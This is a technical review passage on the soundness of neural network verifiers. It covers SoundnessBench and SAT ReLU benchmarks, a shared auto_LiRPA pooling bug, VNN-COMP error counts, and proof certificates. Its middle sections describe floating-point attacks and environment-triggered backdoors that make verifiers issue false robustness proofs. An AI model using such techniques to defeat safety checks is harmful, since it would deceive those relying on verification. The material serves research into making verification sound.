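The benchmark will also become less useful as attacks improve. The 2026 competition used a version with 60 problems. Several tools proved the same 14. Of the other 46, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45, and vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI coding agent, found counterexamples to 39. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks against each new attack. Disclosing the answers also weakens the test. The public description of the 2025 version stated that every property in it was false, so a tool could avoid all errors by never answering "proved".

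### One fault in two verifiers

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT occurred because both tools compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling incorrectly.

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the numbers inside. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The windows lie side by side if the two are equal and overlap if the stride is smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA assumed the kernel size and stride were always equal and gave no warning when they were not.

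Suppose the layer receives the numbers 0, 1, 1, 0 and averages them over a window of width 2. With a stride of 2, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5. With a stride of 1, there is also a middle window, whose average is 1. A program that assumes a stride of 2 when the actual stride is 1 would conclude that no average exceeds 0.5, and could "prove" a property that the middle window violates.

An engineer who distrusted α,β-CROWN might reasonably have checked its results with NeuralSAT. But with activation splitting, the two tools agreed on all ten false proofs, so the check would have made the engineer more confident in a wrong answer. Pothon's ban on shared code and libraries would have ruled out this pair.

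Two independent verifiers are hard to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA. Six of the 13 entrants that year listed a Gurobi licence, which was optional for two of them. Verifiers that share no code may still use the same published methods, and *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that several leading verifiers have errors from rounding.

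The auto_LiRPA developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, helped create SoundnessBench, so the group had published evidence against its own tool. The tool had won competitions without anyone noticing the fault, probably because the competition networks had no average pooling layers whose stride differed from their kernel size.

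### Problems built from logic formulas

Researchers can also obtain problems with known answers by translating them from a field where the answers are easier to establish. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for the competition with a benchmark called SAT ReLU.

Each problem starts as a logic formula over variables that can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and a solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true. Manino generated 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables each, 50 with a solution and 50 without. He turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer. The network has one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true, and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and the second stays at 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is a set of input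 values for which the first output reaches 1 and the second stays at 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

One construction that fits the size of these networks uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. For the clause above, the neuron computes max(0, B − A − C), which is 1 when the clause fails (B is true and A and C are false) and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons. The second output is the sum of max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

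Half the properties in the SAT ReLU benchmark hold and half do not, so it can expose both false proofs and false alarms. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 problems correctly. CORA made one error, and SuperSimple made 14. The benchmark's weakness is that its networks are simple, with no convolution, pooling or attention layers, so even a tool with the average-pooling fault could get a perfect score.

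### Comparing tools and checking bounds

Developers can also look for bugs without knowing the correct answers in advance, by comparing verifiers. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) automates this. It generates test cases from a starting network and property, runs several verifiers on each, and reports a bug if one crashes or gives a different result from the others. Somebody still has to find out which verifier is wrong, because the one that disagrees may be the only one that is right.

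*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) gives a simple rule for finding which verifier is wrong when two disagree. One of them must have reported a counterexample, and running the network on that input shows whether it violates the property. If it does, the verifier that answered "proved" is wrong; otherwise, the one that reported the counterexample is wrong. In the second case, the other verifier's proof could still be false, because a different input might violate the property. Comparing verifiers also cannot reveal a false proof when they all report the property as proved.

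A developer can check a verifier's bounds without a second verifier by running the network on some inputs from the region and checking that every neuron's value stays within the bounds that bound propagation gave it. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong.

Running the network on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with the limits the verifier computed can reveal a bug even when the verifier's final answer is right. Take the toy network whose output is the absolute value of *x*, for *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose a bug makes the verifier compute an upper limit of 0.9 for the output. The property that the output stays below 1.5 is true, so it has no counterexample, but running the network at *x* = 1 gives 1 and exposes the bug. ACT includes a check of this kind. The check covers only the inputs it samples, and ACT's ten penalties in 2026 suggest that it misses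 some bugs.

Some researchers instead check the mathematical rules that verifiers use to compute bounds. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) describes a language for writing these rules and a program that checks them. In its experiments, the program caught every planted error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a lower limit swapped for an upper one, and it usually took less than a second for simple operations. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a similar checker, ProveSound. If ProveSound cannot prove a rule sound, it returns a network on which the rule fails. Neither program examines the fast code that applies the rules to real networks, and that code can still apply a correct rule for averages to the wrong windows.

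### Shrinking a failing case

A developer who knows that a verifier gives a wrong answer still has to find out why. The network being verified may have thousands of neurons, most of them unrelated to the bug.

DelBugV, a tool by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks the network while preserving the faulty verifier's wrong answer. It needs the faulty verifier, a second one that answers correctly, and the counterexample that one of them returned. It runs the network on the counterexample and records which ReLU neurons in a layer are on. It then replaces each neuron that is on with a copy of its input and each one that is off with zero. This makes the layer linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next layer. If the two verifiers still disagree about the smaller network, DelBugV keeps the change and continues. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

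Elsaleh and Katz tried DelBugV on four verifiers that had disagreed in the 2021 competition: Marabou, NNV, NeuralVerification.jl and nnenum. It reduced the networks on which the verifiers failed by 96.8% on average. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, that would leave about ten neurons, few enough to work through by hand.

There is a small risk that the verifiers swap roles as the network shrinks, so that the one that was right becomes wrong. Requiring several reference verifiers to agree makes this less likely. DelBugV always needs a second verifier when the bug is a false proof, but it can confirm an invalid counterexample just by running the network. DelBugV cannot find bugs itself, so it is most useful after a benchmark such as SoundnessBench has produced a failing case.

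### Counting errors in the competition

VNN-COMP publishes the number of incorrect results for each tool. The 2025 organisers counted these twice, first accepting only counterexamples that strictly broke the property, then also accepting those that came within a millionth of breaking it. The table covers the main ("regular") track and lists tools by their 2026 ranking.

| 2026 place | Tool | Incorrect, 2025 (strict) | Incorrect, 2025 (with tolerance) | Incorrect, 2026 |
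|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | not entered | not entered | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | not entered | not entered | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | not entered | not entered | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | not entered | not entered | 10 |
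| 11 | nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | not entered | not entered | 955 |

In these counts, the organisers include both false proofs and cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied an invalid counterexample or none at all. The two years are hard to compare because the benchmarks, the entrants and the rules for accepting counterexamples all changed.

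Most of Agate's 955 errors seem to be harmless. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes much of the poor result to the late bug in the code that processes counterexamples after the search, which made them invalid. The detailed results support this. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties and the best tools found 662 genuine counterexamples, so Agate had probably found real violations and then recorded them incorrectly. This cannot explain all the penalties, because on three other benchmarks Agate received more penalties than there are known violations. Shriver has since fixed the bug and improved the tests that should have caught it.

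SobolBox has the opposite problem. Its "unsat" answers are unsound, according to its developer. In 2025, it got credit for 1,122 such answers under the strict count. With the tolerance of a millionth, it got credit for only 740, and the other 382 became errors. The tolerance also added errors, though fewer, for NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT. Each added error was a "proved" answer that a borderline counterexample now contradicted.

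In 2026 the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "proved" answers and marked only two of its results as incorrect. It got a perfect score on two benchmarks. Most of the 204 properties probably hold, since other tools proved a similar number of properties on the same benchmarks, but SobolBox did not prove any of them. The organisers judge a tool's answers and do not examine how the tool reached them.

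The 150-point penalty for an error is also weaker than it seems, because a tool's score on a benchmark cannot fall below zero. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems and made 86 errors. This gave it −3,270 points, which counted as zero, so further errors there would not have lowered its score. It still finished fourth overall, and would have overtaken PyRAT for third place if it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases that the organisers marked as incorrect.

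Ladner and colleagues plan to test soundness more rigorously. They will explore checking tools' results against the known answers to problems such as those in SAT ReLU, so that a tool could lose points for a false proof even if no other entrant finds the counterexample. In the longer term, they want every tool to supply a proof with each "unsat" answer.

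## When the verified network is not the one that runs

A bug-free verifier can still prove a property that the network running in a car or an aircraft does not have. Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds after almost every addition and multiplication. The rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, the software library and the chip, and they can make the program violate a property that holds for the formula.

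*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. They assume it for the network and for their own calculations, although both run on ordinary computers.

### How the order of a sum changes the result

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. Just above 1 it is about 0.0000001, but near 100,000,000 it is 8. The computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, so moving the brackets in a sum can change the answer:

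(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Suppose a driving network brakes when a score exceeds 0.5, and the score is this sum. In exact arithmetic the score is 1, so the car brakes. A program that adds from left to right gets 0, so the car does not brake. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic will prove that the car brakes, which is correct for the formula but not for the program.

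Few trained networks contain numbers that differ in size as much as these, but every network contains long sums, and the user rarely controls the order of addition. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order in which a program adds up a neuron's inputs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing the same convolution layer, all available through PyTorch, and found that their rounding errors usually differed.

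Rounding can also break a mathematical property of a single function. SoftSign, which computes *x* / (1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for 15, but about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286.

### The first attacks

Jia and Rinard turned rounding errors into a systematic attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands each question to the solver Gurobi. They trained ordinary image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, and left the networks alone. The attack only chose the images:

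1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves local robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use MIPVerify itself to find the image in the permitted region that comes closest to a wrong classification.
3. Change that image's pixels at random, by about two ten-millionths at a time, until the running network misclassifies it.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on all five implementations, 320 cases in total, and found a counterexample to MIPVerify's proof in 82. The most vulnerable implementation used Winograd convolution, a graphics-card method that runs faster but has larger rounding errors. They found counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. Many of the other attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time in the second step.

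The darkened images lie on the edge of a wrong answer by design, so the 82 successes don't measure how often rounding would cause a false proof by accident. But someone who can choose the inputs can find cases in which MIPVerify's proof is false.

Looser verifiers were harder to attack. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard then gave the attacker control of the network's weights as well. They built a network with one neuron that, in exact arithmetic, comes right up to the point of switching on but never does. CROWN proved that the neuron stayed off. In all five implementations, rounding switched it on for some inputs, by just enough to exceed a competing score of one ten-millionth and change the classification.

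Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed networks that cause a complete verifier to miscalculate their robustness because of rounding errors. Murray describes these networks as containing a backdoor, a hidden fault that certain trigger inputs activate. The attack exploited rounding inside the verifier's solver, so a verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors can resist it.

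### A backdoor that the environment triggers

That defence does not help against the attack that Szász and colleagues describe in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The attacker supplies a network, which the customer verifies before using it. The environment in which the network runs then triggers the attack, for example through the order in which it adds numbers or the precision it uses. The attacker does not tamper with the verifier and does not need to control any input.

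The sum above can serve as such a trigger. A few neurons compute it, and the rest of the network classifies correctly if the result is 1 and swaps two classes if the result is 0. The network then works correctly on one machine and maliciously on another, with the same weights and input.

A verifier can be sound for the network in exact arithmetic and still miss this. Suppose it tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds the limits outwards. If it subtracts first, it gets limits of 1 and 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic. A machine that adds first gets 0, which is outside those limits. If the verifier had also added first in 32-bit arithmetic, its limits would have been 0 and 8, which cover both results. Whether the proof holds for the deployed program therefore depends on the verifier using the same order and precision, and the customer may not know if it did.

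Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers with networks of this kind, and the attack worked on all of them. Checking the weights for suspicious constants is not a reliable defence because, as Jia and Rinard point out, an attacker can hide a factor of ten million by spreading it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

### How often ordinary networks are affected

Murray investigated whether rounding matters without an attacker, using a verifier that rests on a single inequality:

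*m*(*x*) > *L* × ε

Here *m*(*x*) is the margin by which the winning class outscores another class at the input *x*, and ε is the radius of the region around *x*. *L* is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the inequality holds for every other class, no input within ε of *x* can change the decision. The version that Murray attacked does all its own calculations in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false proof had to come from rounding in the network.

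Murray found false proofs on three normally trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, a search for ordinary images that refute the proofs found none.

Murray then tampered with the digit classifier's weights, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The tampered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still reported proofs for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those proofs were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false proofs, the latter 7.9% of that network's proofs.

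So rounding is unlikely to be the weakest part of a safety argument for a normally trained 32-bit network at a radius of practical interest. But the verifier can't confirm this, because its calculation looks the same for the tampered and the untampered network. The risk also grows at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found counterexamples at radii of up to 0.009, and specialised AI chips often use 16 bits or even 8.

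### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect itself against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT does this, and its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it maintains "floating-point soundness". This alone makes the limits valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but that is not enough to protect against a trigger in the environment.

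ERAN, an older verifier, also widens its limits to cover the rounding errors of the running network. This makes robustness much harder to prove, because each widened limit causes further widening in the next layer. Murray ran ERAN's 32-bit mode on five image classifiers. It proved robustness for 90.46% of the correctly classified test images on the digit network, but for 0.02% or less on each of the other four. It would have proved between 41% and 74% on those four if it had assumed exact arithmetic. At 64 bits the widening did not lower the percentages, but that is of little use to an engineer whose network runs at 32 bits.

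Even then, the proof covers only certain ways of running the network. Jia and Rinard warn that Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip would invalidate such a guarantee or require changes to the analysis. They suggest that every verifier of this kind state which implementations its proofs cover, which would be a sensible requirement for a tool used in a safety case.

### Adding an error term

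Murray's own method keeps the simple inequality and subtracts an allowance for rounding:

*m̂*(*x*) − *L* × ε − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

The running network computes the margin *m̂*(*x*), which may exceed the exact margin at *x* by up to *E*₁. The exact margin can fall by up to *L* × ε between *x* and another input in the region. At that other input, the computed margin may be lower than the exact one by up to *E*₂. If *m̂*(*x*) is still positive after subtracting all three amounts, the running network makes the same decision throughout the region. A larger value of *L* could not replace *E*₁ and *E*₂, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical.

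The method finds the two allowances by working forward through the network. If *D* is a limit on the accumulated error after one layer, the limit after the next is α*D* + β, where α is the most that the layer can amplify an incoming error and β is the rounding error that it adds. β grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. On the tampered networks it is so large that the method proves nothing at the standard radii, which is the right outcome. The limit on each layer's error holds for any order of addition, so changing the order cannot push the error past it.

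These limits assume the worst case at every layer. Before deployment, a team can tighten them by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit results differ. For each network and tool, the table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust. Murray's 32-bit figures include this 64-bit comparison.

| Test images | Murray, exact arithmetic assumed | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact arithmetic assumed | ERAN, 32-bit (adapted) |
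|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

Since ERAN's 32-bit mode proved so little, Murray adapted its 64-bit mode to allow for most 32-bit rounding errors. The adapted version leaves some of them out, so ERAN's full loss would be larger. The comparison probably also favors Murray's method because the networks were trained with a procedure designed for Lipschitz checks. It is fairer to measure each tool's loss against its own exact-arithmetic result, and by that measure ERAN lost far more than Murray's method on every network except the digit classifier.

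Accounting for rounding also lowered Murray's result most on the photographs. Without the 64-bit measurement, the figure for them would have been 16.96%, less than half of what the method proves when it ignores rounding. Checking one image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a calculation of at most a few minutes for each network, so speed is not a problem.

So far the method handles only plain, fully connected ReLU networks. At 16 bits, neither it nor the adapted ERAN proves anything. The method assumes that the machine follows the usual rounding standard, so it does not cover some specialised chips or some operations that libraries merge for speed. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it.

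### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to translate the network into a C program and verify it with a general software verifier. Such verifiers already model the exact behaviour of floating-point numbers, so in principle the gap between the verified network and the one that runs disappears.

Manino and colleagues tested how well this works with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 adjustable numbers. Each program contains a property to prove or refute, which holds in 450 of them and fails in 462. For many of the simplest programs, the researchers established the right answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. For others, the answer follows from how they built the network, as in SAT ReLU, Manino's benchmark for neural network verifiers. The evidence is weakest for 125 properties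 from the neural network competition, which are labelled true based only on results from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

Eight software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False passes | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
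| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly. Four of the eight tools gave wrong answers. Most of the errors were false alarms, but PeSCo's ten were all false passes on SAT ReLU networks. ESBMC had the best record among the tools that made no errors. All the researchers in the study help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified, like the others.

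The tools did best on single layers and functions. They did worse on networks that control a simulated cart, aircraft or spacecraft, although these networks have only a few hundred neurons. CBMC answered 80 of the 296 questions about them, and the other seven tools answered none.

Part of the problem comes from functions such as the exponential, which C programs take from a standard mathematical library. C does not specify their exact results, and many verifiers lack a model of what they compute. For the 180 programs that call these functions, Manino and colleagues supplied the code of two real libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, and ran the verifiers again.

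Adding MUSL helped some tools and harmed others. CBMC's verdicts fell from 169 to 57 and Pinaka's from 127 to 58, but nearly all the lost verdicts were wrong, and the number of correct ones hardly changed. Both tools had probably allowed an unknown function to return impossible values before, and so reported faults that could not occur. CPAChecker's verdicts rose from 0 to 27 and PeSCo's from 3 to 37, but most of them were wrong. ESBMC's fell from 66 to 54, presumably because it had more code to analyse. An engineer who adds a correct model of the library therefore cannot assume that the results will improve.

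Benchmarks with known answers help developers fix their tools. An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on these programs because of a fault in a general proof method that nobody had noticed until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. The next version gave none. Progress since then has been uneven, with ESBMC answering 231 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly in 2025, and 114 correctly and none incorrectly in 2026.

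### Fixing the environment

The simplest remedy is to specify exactly how the network will run, including the library version, the order of operations and the chip, and to check everything under those conditions. This requires no new mathematics, but the evidence applies only to that configuration. A new graphics driver or a cheaper chip could change the results, so the team would have to check again.

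A designer can instead make small differences between machines harmless, as Jia and Rinard suggest. Suppose every weight is a whole multiple of one fixed step and every neuron's value is a whole multiple of another. Then every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error, and every machine gets the same answer. However, this makes the network coarser, and researchers know less about training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

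Whether a counterexample works can depend on the environment in which the network runs. Kaulen and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where a verifier found them but not on the machine that checked them. Manino and colleagues saw a similar effect when they translated problems from the 2022 competition into C. For two of the 208 properties known to fail, none of the recorded counterexamples worked in the translated program, so they dropped both properties.

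Even a counterexample can be hard to check, because when an output is close to the boundary of a property, the result may depend on the software and hardware used to run the network. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore specified a reference environment with fixed versions of Python, ONNX and the program that runs the networks. They ran it on the CPU of whichever type of machine a tool's developers had chosen, so results may still vary somewhat between processors.

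### Why a tolerance changes the problem

Because counterexamples had failed on other hardware, the 2025 organisers also scored the tools with a tolerance of a millionth. With this tolerance, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

A tolerance replaces the property with a different one. Suppose the toy network outputs the absolute value of *x*, for *x* between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.0000005. The property is true because the output never exceeds 1. But at *x* = 1 the output is within a millionth of the limit, so a checker with a tolerance of one millionth would accept *x* = 1 as a counterexample and mark a correct proof as an error. Some of the errors that the tolerance added to the 2025 counts may have been correct proofs of this kind. Loosening the limits on the input has the same effect, because it allows inputs that the property doesn't cover.

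Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie in the permitted region, with no tolerance, and the organisers run it in the reference environment. If the output breaks the property, again with no tolerance, the counterexample counts in full and any tool that reported "proved" gets a penalty. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but no other tool loses points.

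This is fair to both tools, since neither may have made a mistake. It also means that two tools can give opposite answers to the same question and both get full marks. A false proof can also escape a penalty if the only known counterexamples are that close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is itself a rounded calculation, and that the status of borderline cases will always depend on the environment.

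Unlike a competition, an engineer can choose to prove a stronger property than the system needs. If rounding on the machine that will run the network can change a score by at most δ, a proof that the exact score stays above δ also shows that the computed score stays positive. The bound δ has to come from an analysis like Murray's. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and then claiming it at 0.09999 to be safe, because a guessed allowance may be too small.

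## Checking a result without trusting the tool that produced it

Running the network once is usually enough to check a counterexample, but no number of runs can confirm a result of "proved". To make that result checkable, the verifier has to output a certificate, which is a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check step by step.

With certificates, developers can make the verifier as complicated as they like. If a bug or rounding error makes a proof invalid, its certificate should fail the check, leaving the user with no answer instead of a false proof.

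### A contradiction that anyone can add up

Certificates for neural networks rely on a fact about linear inequalities. Suppose a tool reports that no number *x* satisfies both of these:

*x* ≤ 1

*x* ≥ 2

The second is the same as −*x* ≤ −2. Adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no such *x* exists.

Some contradictions appear only after multiplying. For example, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 3, *x* ≥ 1 and *y* ≥ 2 have no common solution, and adding the first, the second and twice the third gives 0 ≤ −2. Farkas' lemma states that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. The multipliers are the certificate. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, sets out what a checker has to confirm. If the inequalities are *Av* ≤ *b* and the multipliers are λ, it must check that

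λ ≥ 0, λᵀ*A* = 0 and λᵀ*b* < 0

No multiplier may be negative, the variables must cancel, and the right-hand sides must add up to a negative number. A checker that omitted the first condition would accept false proofs that inequalities have no solution. For example, *x* ≤ 1 and *x* ≤ 2 have many solutions, but multiplying the second by −1 without reversing the inequality gives −*x* ≤ −2, and adding this to the first gives 0 ≤ −1.

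Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can therefore use exact fractions even if the solver used rounded numbers.

### From one contradiction to a proof about a network

A ReLU neuron becomes linear once we know whether it is on or off, and the proof-producing version of Marabou uses this fact. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes Marabou's proofs as trees in which each fork splits a question into two cases and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate.

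The toy network from earlier shows how this works. Its output *y* is max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1, and the property is that *y* stays below 1.5. A counterexample would need *y* ≥ 1.5. The proof splits on the first neuron:

- If the first neuron is on, *x* is at least 0 and the neuron outputs *x*. The second neuron's input is at most 0, so it outputs 0. Then *x* − *y* must equal 0, but it is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.
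- If the first neuron is off, *x* is at most 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The second neuron outputs −*x*. Then −*x* − *y* must equal 0, but it is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Both cases are impossible and together they cover every *x*, so the property holds. The checker confirms that the fork covers both possibilities and that each leaf contains a contradiction. In Marabou's variant of Farkas' lemma, the variables do not have to cancel completely. The checker uses each variable's lower or upper limit to calculate the largest value the sum can take, so a small rounding error in the multipliers only weakens the contradiction slightly.

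The step from "the second neuron's input is at most 0" to "it outputs 0" is a bound-tightening lemma. It relies on the definition of ReLU, so linear arithmetic alone cannot justify it. Similarly, if a ReLU neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so the verifier can lower an earlier input bound of 7 to 5. The proof records each lemma separately, with a vector of multipliers for the linear part and a named rule for the rest.

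These proofs cover only networks built from piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU and max pooling. The vision transformers on which Marabou gave false proofs in 2023 are excluded because they use softmax, which is not piecewise linear.

### What the proofs cost

Marabou records every lemma as it deduces it, including many that the finished proof does not need. On the ACAS Xu questions that every tested version could solve, the original version's proofs contained 302,021 vectors on average. Each vector has one entry for each of the roughly 600 equations that describe the network, so an average proof written out in full would contain about 180 million numbers. The original version exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions.

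Isac and colleagues shrink these proofs in two steps. When Marabou closes a leaf, the first step traces which lemmas the leaf's certificate uses and which earlier lemmas those depend on, so that Marabou can delete the rest. The second step removes lemmas that the certificate uses but does not need. Suppose a sum must equal 0 but is at most −2, and one lemma accounts for 1 of that 2. Without the lemma, the sum is still at most −1, so the contradiction still holds. The program drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops when dropping another would remove the contradiction.

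The table gives averages before and after both steps.

| Benchmark | Vectors in the proof | Verification time (seconds) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87.0 → 93.0 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Digit classifier (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
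| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

On the digit classifier, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. Shrinking the proofs made verification 24% slower there, but the total time for verification and checking fell from 2,911 seconds to 1,849. On ACAS Xu, the first shrinking step removed 80.4% of the vectors by itself, and adding the second raised this only to 82.5%. The tool resolved 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions with the first step alone, 148 with both steps and 123 in its original version.

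One ACAS Xu question either exhausted the memory or produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on that question. The property may still hold, but without the check, Marabou would have reported it as proved and a user would have had no reason to doubt the result.

These experiments started from a version of Marabou that already produces proofs, so they do not measure how much producing proofs slows it down. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that producing proofs limits a verifier because the proofs fill the memory and because the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that its proof format cannot express.

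The sentence classifiers give a rough idea of the combined effect. With 2.5 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory per question, Marabou with both steps answered 818 of the 1,080 questions and ran out of memory on 208, although each network has only 128 hidden neurons. NeuralSAT solved 963 in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 20 seconds per question. The comparison is unfair to Marabou because NeuralSAT had a graphics card and far more memory. NeuralSAT also made many errors in the competition.

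Proof production is still limited to small networks. Isac and colleagues found only four competition benchmarks on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably. The largest network they describe has seven layers of 250 neurons.

### Two proposals without measurements

A verifier could also shrink the network before proving anything about it. Elboher and colleagues propose combining Marabou with CORA, which can merge neurons that have similar limits. In their example, three neurons feed an output with weights 1, 1 and −5. For the inputs being checked, the first two neurons are always 0 and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. CORA can replace all three with an unknown amount between −0.55 and −0.45 that is added to the output. The smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original.

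The certificate would combine a proof that the property holds for the smaller network with a proof that the smaller network covers the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to show whether the property holds, the method refines it and tries again. Any fast verifier can do this search, because the method produces a proof only after the search succeeds. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller proofs, but they have not yet implemented or tested the method.

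Gokavarapu proposes to reuse certificates between branches of the search. If a certificate shows that two neurons cannot both be on, the verifier can skip every later case in which both are on. The verifier could also combine the limits from two branches into one for their parent. For example, if an output is at most 0.8 in one half of a region and at most 0.9 in the other, it is at most 0.9 in the whole region. Gokavarapu proves that the method is sound and outlines an experiment to test it on the competition benchmarks. Until somebody runs that experiment, nobody knows whether tracking the certificates takes more computation than it saves.

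### Proving the tool correct instead

A certificate covers a single result. If developers prove that the tool itself is correct, the proof covers all its results, and nobody has to store or check hundreds of thousands of vectors each time.

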